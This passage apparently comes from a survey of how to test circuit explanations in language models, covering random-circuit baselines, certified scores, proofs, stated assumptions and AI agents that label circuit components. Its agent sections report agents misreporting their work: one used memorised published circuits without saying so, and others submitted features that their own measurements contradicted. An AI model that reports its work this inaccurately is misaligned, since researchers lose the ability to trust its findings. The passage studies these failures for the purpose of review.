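Researchers usually compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) makes this a formal test, which a circuit passes if it is more faithful than a chosen fraction of random circuits. Each of the 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted beat 100 random ones. A circuit no better than a random draw would have only a 1 in 101 chance of doing so. But this test is easy to pass, because random connections often don't form a path from the input to the output. It becomes harder if the random circuits must resemble the proposed one, for example by having the same mix of heads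 and MLP blocks.

Search methods need extra checks because they can exploit the score they optimize. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to find circuits, adds two tests to the comparison with random circuits. The first is that ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and the second is that the circuit should contain the components people found earlier. The comparison with earlier work is useful but not decisive, since published circuits can be incomplete.

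### Certifying the result of an intervention

A score from a limited number of interventions is only an estimate. The formula given earlier for its uncertainty doesn't hold if the researcher stops when the score looks good. In July 2026, Asiaee proposed ranges that stay valid however often the researcher looks. In the simplest version, the true average lies within

b = √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

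of the measured one after n tests. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The values of δₙ for all possible n add up to δ, so the total chance of ever being wrong is at most 5%. After 80 tests, b is about 28 percentage points, compared with 15 for a number fixed in advance. A more elaborate version gives much narrower ranges when the scores vary little. With 2,000 tests of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, it narrowed b from about 7 points to 0.5.

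Asiaee also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They then give those tests less weight in the average, so the score still reflects the original mix of interventions.

In the IOI experiment, patching circuits of 3 to 13 heads restored an average of 96–97% of the original behaviour. About 100 to 120 tests were enough to certify each circuit at 90% or more. The three-head circuit contained only name movers. Patching them restores an answer the model has already worked out, so the high score doesn't show how the model ruled out the repeated name. Asiaee states that certification makes an estimate reliable but doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is correct.

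Agreement can also be much lower under severe interventions than under mild ones. A compressed image classifier agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. A certified score should therefore come with a description of the interventions used to obtain it.

### Test models with known circuits

Nobody knows the true algorithm of an ordinary language model, so researchers also test their methods on models whose algorithm they chose. Tracr, a tool from DeepMind, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train transformers that are more realistic than Tracr's to follow a known algorithm in *InterpBench*. During training, they swap activations between inputs and reward the model when its output changes as the algorithm's output would. They also train the components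 that the algorithm doesn't use to have no effect on the output. The MIB benchmark includes one of their models, which has a known IOI circuit.

Sun and Toneva used known algorithms to check their test of whether two models share a method. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 different transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Agreement was high between models with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test therefore distinguished models that could not be told apart by accuracy alone.

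A method that can't find the built-in circuit in a compiled transformer is suspect, but one that can may still fail on an ordinary model. Rai and colleagues warn that findings from compiled transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones. The circuit is easier to find in a compiled transformer because the components outside it do nothing, whereas an ordinary model has backup heads and redundant pathways.

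### Proving what a model will do

A test on sampled prompts doesn't show what happens on other prompts, but a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that output the largest number in a list.

The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each from 1 to 64, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. An explanation can make the proof shorter. Suppose the model always attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A proof might then check how much more attention each number gets than each smaller one, which takes only 2,016 comparisons, and bound the effect of everything else.

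Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations let the researchers prove higher model accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore proposes using such proofs to judge explanations from any method. The strength of the guarantee reflects how accurate the explanation is, and the proof's length reflects how simple it is.

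The main obstacle to such a proof is the many small errors that an explanation leaves out. Suppose there are ten, and each can move the logit difference by up to 0.5. If their signs were random, the total would typically be about 1.6. But a proof must cover the case where all ten push the same way, for a total of 5, so it fails if the right answer leads by 4. A large language model has far more such errors, so for now such proofs are realistic only for very small models.

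### Stating what a test assumes

A measured effect supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, which statisticians call identification assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers should state these assumptions, as economists do when they claim that a policy had an effect. They list common assumptions for each method:

| Method | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves untested |
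|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The logit difference changes | The patch acts through pathways the model normally uses, and the circuit includes all of them |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Activating a feature changes the model's behaviour | The learned features are the model's own units and don't split into simpler ones |
| Distributed alignment search | Swaps give the predicted answers | The search found a variable instead of constructing one |
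| Probing with ablation | Removing a direction changes the output | The information is concentrated there, and the ablation removed all of it |

These assumptions can fail. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

Their proposal has five requirements:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
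2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions and the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions change if it is wrong, or name a finding that would count against it.
5. The authors discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

An audit of ten prominent papers found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so partly.

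Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section. But these coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text, and the result adds little to the first audit. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved these disagreements, the number of papers that used a score in place of an assumption ranged from 19 to 26. The ten papers in the first audit were hand-picked and had only one coder, so that audit can't show how common the problem is.

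The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu consider the objections that formal disclosure is premature and that the new sections could become boilerplate. Boilerplate seems the more serious worry, since authors can write that a patch is assumed not to activate dormant pathways without checking. The fourth requirement is the best protection, because authors must either run a test or commit to what would change their minds.

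### A checklist for accepting or rejecting claims

Each claim in an explanation can be judged separately. A reviewer of the IOI study, for example, could accept that the S-inhibition heads carry a position signal to the name movers, but ask the authors to limit their claim about the three-step algorithm to prompts with one repeated name.

The table gives two grades of evidence for each kind of claim. A claim that has only lower-grade evidence should be treated as a hypothesis worth investigating further.

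| Claim | Lower grade: suggestive | Higher grade: enough to accept for now | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location:** the behaviour depends on these components | Gradient estimates, or ablation on a few prompts | Real patching in both directions on new prompts, with a larger effect than random components and another task's circuit | Patching or ablating the whole group, along with any suspected backups, does no more than the controls |
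| **Meaning:** a component represents this variable | A probe, a lens, an attention pattern or an automatic description | Swapping only the claimed content changes the answer as predicted, including on prompts where rival labels disagree | Content with a different value of the variable leaves the answer unchanged although the whole activation matters, or a rival label predicts the answers better |
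| **Interaction:** one component uses what another writes | Two heads with matching attention patterns, or a connection in an attribution graph | Changing only this connection, with other routes held fixed, has the predicted effect on the receiver and the answer | Changing the connection has no effect on the receiver |
| **Whole algorithm:** these steps produce the answer | High faithfulness, or correct answers from the proposed program | Swaps of each variable, alone and together, give the predicted answers, ablating the circuit removes the behaviour, and a copy with random weights fails the same tests | Swaps reliably produce an answer that the algorithm rules out, or the model still performs the task without the circuit |
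| **Scope:** the explanation covers these prompts or models | A good average on the original template | Separate results for new words, templates and formats, and for every model that the claim covers | The model succeeds on a group of prompts within the claimed scope, but the predicted swaps fail there |

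## Giving the work to AI agents

Testing every claim in an explanation takes many experiments. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit has 26 heads, and each head's label may need several rounds of patching. In 2026, several groups gave this work to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, read the results and choose the next step. Most of these agents start with a circuit that researchers have located and have to work out what each component does.

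### How HYVE explains a circuit

Khan and colleagues introduced HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) in June 2026. It receives a model, a list of the components in the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. It then works through the components one at a time:

1. **Observe.** HYVE plans how to describe the component's behaviour, for example by comparing its output on different tokens, and writes and runs the code. It may not intervene yet.
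2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes a testable claim about what the component computes.
3. **Validate.** It plans an intervention that could support or refute the claim, runs it and gives a verdict. Its instructions say to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous. After a refutation, it returns to step 2 with the failed claim as something to avoid.

HYVE has five attempts to run code at each stage and can try three hypotheses per component. If all three fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. Finally, it tags each component with one of five roles and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

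One test model reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a", the answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Its circuit has an MLP block in the first layer and an attention head in the second. HYVE observed that the block's output differed by about 2.65 between "x" and other letters, but by at most 0.07 among the other letters. It hypothesized that the block detects "x". Swapping the block's outputs for "x" and "c" had 97% of the full effect in one direction and 99% in the other, and the hypothesis was correct.

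The head attends equally to every position so far and averages the block's signal, which for "c, x, a" gives (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3. HYVE was right that the head computes the share, but wrong that it does so by attending mainly to positions with an "x". HYVE planned to test its account by mean-ablating the head and seeing how the output changed, but ablation would damage the answers whichever account was correct. Forcing the head to attend equally to every position would be a better test, because this should leave the answers unchanged only if the head already does so.

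### What the benchmark scores mean

Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, using the small transformers that Gupta and colleagues had trained to follow known algorithms. They left out the two IOI models because an agent might already know the IOI circuit from published papers. Two language models scored the written descriptions, and the lower of the two scores counted. People rated the validation plans, but only for 17 components.

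| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |
| Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because three of the tags in this benchmark apply only to MLP blocks and the other two only to attention heads. An agent that called every MLP block a "mapper" (it transforms each position separately) and every head an "aggregator" (it summarizes several positions) would tag 104 of the 163 components correctly, or 64%, without running any experiments. The component descriptions are a harder test, and no model reached 0.6 on them.

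A correct task description is also only weak evidence that HYVE understood the circuit, because HYVE can see examples of inputs and outputs and is instructed to trust them over the mechanism it has found if the two conflict. Khan and colleagues did not score HYVE's account of how information flows between components, so the benchmark tests claims about meaning much more than claims about interaction.

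### Why validation was the weak stage

Removing the observation stage lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 18 percentage points for Claude, 10 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-5.4 and 2 for Qwen. Removing validation lowered it by 10, 14, 3 and 1 points, respectively. Both stages help, but Gemini still described 69% of the tasks correctly without validation. Khan and colleagues stress that even correct descriptions need a causal test before anyone accepts them as explanations of the mechanism.

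For each of the three proprietary models, 16 of 17 hypotheses followed fully from the model's own observations. Validation failed more often, either because the plan tested only part of the claim or because the code didn't run. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but nearly half of its code runs failed, while Claude's code almost always ran. Typical coding errors included giving an array the wrong shape and not accounting for the start-of-text token, which shifts every position by one.

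Newer models and better software tools will probably reduce the coding errors. Weak plans may be harder to fix, because even people disagree about which plans are sound. The two human raters' agreement on this was only 0.37, compared with 0.83 on whether a component description was correct.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on the same Claude model as HYVE but without HYVE's fixed steps. It described 77% of the tasks correctly, as many as HYVE. It ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. A reader would have to check the logs to see this difference, because it doesn't appear in the final descriptions.

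### An arithmetic circuit in Llama

The circuits in the benchmark have about two components on average. For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used ten components from Llama-3-8B's circuit for prompts of the form "A+B+C=", based on the last-token account of addition. They first established reference roles with their own interventions on 99 prompts. Five heads in layers 15 and 16 carry the three numbers to the last token, some only as backups, and an MLP block in layer 20 helps with the calculation. The other four components appear important under the logit lens, but removing any one of them lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

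The logit lens can be misleading here, as it is for head 28.18. Applied to this head's output, the lens ranks the right answer first on 22% of prompts, more often than for any other late head. But the head attends more to the start-of-text token than to the three numbers combined, and the model still answers every prompt correctly without it.

Human raters judged Claude's descriptions correct for eight of the ten components and partly correct for the other two. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it treated a logit-lens signal or a position as a cause. On the benchmark, Gemini's component descriptions had scored slightly higher than Claude's, so good results on small test models may not carry over to real ones.

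Claude used the loop to investigate head 16.1, which it first claimed was a main carrier of the third number, C. Ablating the head changed nothing, so Claude rejected the claim and proposed that the head is a backup for heads 15.3 and 15.31. Ablating all three together supported this. In the researchers' own tests, accuracy was 41% without the other two heads and fell to 12% when they removed 16.1 as well. Stopping after the first ablation would have led to the wrong conclusion that head 16.1 was irrelevant.

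This case study covers only ten components, and Khan and colleagues wrote the reference roles themselves. Still, the difference between eight correct and one correct is large enough to matter when choosing a model for this work.

### When the agent may already know the answer

The obvious way to grade an agent's explanation of a naturally trained model is to compare it with a published one. Haklay and colleagues tested this approach in March 2026. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, analysed six published circuits with 8 to 64 attention heads. It could inspect attention patterns, use the logit lens, patch activations and write new prompts, and it used these tools about 14 times per component. It then grouped components that seemed to do the same job. GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions to the experts' labels.

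The agent seemed competitive with the experts. Surprisingly, so did a much simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of experimental results once and couldn't run follow-up experiments. Haklay and colleagues point out that comparing only the final answers gives the agent no credit for testing its ideas on new prompts. They also found two deeper problems.

First, expert labels can be doubtful. The "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M often attends most to a different token. In a LLaMA-7B circuit that tracks which object is in which box, the original study labelled 40 heads as fetching the right object, but some of them didn't do so consistently on 500 examples. An agent that describes such a head accurately may lose points for contradicting the label.

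The second is memorization. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the types of heads with their layer and head numbers, including all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though it got some head numbers wrong. Yet during the analysis Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task. Most explanations avoided the published terms, and the results were imperfect, so a reader would have seen no obvious sign of memorization.

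An agent can also make a good guess at the algorithm without remembering the published work. Claude said it didn't recognize the box-tracking circuit, but it often described an algorithm much like the published one.

To find out whether the agent used its evidence on IOI, Haklay and colleagues mixed every experimental result with a shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

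If the agent relied only on memory, the noise should barely affect its performance. Performance fell substantially when α was above 0.7, so memory can't explain all of the agent's success. At lower values of α, performance hardly fell, which could mean that the agent could still detect the pattern through the noise or that it used memory to supply what the noise hid.

### Swapping components that should do the same job

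Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't need expert labels. If two heads really do the same job, then giving one head the other's weights should leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged. They swap the weights that determine where the heads attend, and separately the weights that determine what they copy. The distance between two heads is

distance = ½ (√JSD_attend + √JSD_copy)

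where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much a swap changes the model's next-token probabilities and is zero if nothing changes.

A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a name mover has a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, then s = 0.6. A negative score means that the head would fit better in another group. The average over all heads measures the quality of the grouping:

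| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Groups from the one-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

On every circuit, the agent's groups were better than random ones but, on average, worse than the experts'. Results varied a lot between runs, and the score could help researchers choose the best run. For four of the circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts', but for IOI in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship between score and agreement.

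This test is useful because an agent can't pass it by repeating a famous label, although remembering the published groups would still help. But it scores only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and describe them all wrongly. Heads that hardly affect the output may also seem interchangeable, since swapping their weights changes little whatever they do.

### Systems that also do the localization

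HYVE and the agent built by Haklay and colleagues both start from a known circuit. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates every step from prompt to labelled circuit, but uses a fixed pipeline rather than an agent that revises its ideas. It finds influential neurons with RelP, groups those that depend on similar input tokens and promote similar outputs, and has language models describe each group.

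Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Ablating a group that ADAG had linked to capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas". Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These results fit the earlier manual account, but having that account also makes the task easy to check. The researchers still had to choose the number of groups by hand.

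ADAG's descriptions of how the groups affect the output scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for a human expert's. But ADAG used the same score to pick the best of 20 attempts, so the comparison is biased in its favour.

Patel, Zhang and Hu tried an even simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026). They gave a language model short descriptions of the features in an attribution graph and asked it to group the features. This takes a person one to two hours per graph, while the model did it for about 5 to 60 cents. For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, the model found a group for the unstated state or country. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

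The low cost lets researchers search for behaviour worth studying. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia snippets, had another model pick ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water.

Other agents search for single features instead of circuits. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report that a refined description beat the original for 64–83% of features, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because up to four refined descriptions competed with one original, and a random choice among five would favour a refined one 80% of the time. The causal test in their system is also optional, and by default its result does not affect how descriptions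 are ranked.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents in September. Each agent had to find the feature that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The best score for separating texts with the concept from other texts was 92.9 out of 100, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The best score for making the model express the concept was only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. But the agents could measure only activations during their search, so they could not test a feature's causal effect before submitting it. The gap therefore reflects the limits of activation evidence as much as the agents' ability.

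Some agents also misread their own test results. On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that was more active on the English control text (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). The same model read its results correctly when looking for a "cat" feature. It tested a candidate on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that the feature detected the letters "cat", and rejected it.

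### What to check in an agent's report

A reviewer can apply the same standards to an agent's explanation as to a human's, including whether each test could have refuted the claim and whether it allowed for backup components. The reviewer should also check how the agent reached its explanation:

- **Did the intervention run?** Find the code and its output in the log. HYVE has to give a verdict after five attempts even if its code never worked, so "supported" and "refuted" can both rest on incomplete results.
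- **Do the numbers support the words?** Compare the main claims with the raw measurements, including the controls. One agent in the study by Tan and colleagues dismissed a strong response to a text without symptoms as negligible, then submitted the feature as a detector of symptoms.
- **Does each claim follow from its test?** The agent built by Haklay and colleagues correctly reported that IOI head 9.9 promotes the name of the recipient. It added that the head doesn't encode which name this is, because patching failed to transfer specific names. This conflicts with the copying test by Wang and colleagues, and the patch may have failed only because other name movers still favoured the original name.
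- **What failed?** Ask for the refuted hypotheses, the crashed experiments and the components that the agent never resolved. A tentative label should still look tentative in the final report.
- **Could the agent have known the answer?** Ask the same model about the circuit without giving it any tools or results. If it knows the published account, repeat the analysis with shuffled results, or test a prediction that the published work doesn't contain.
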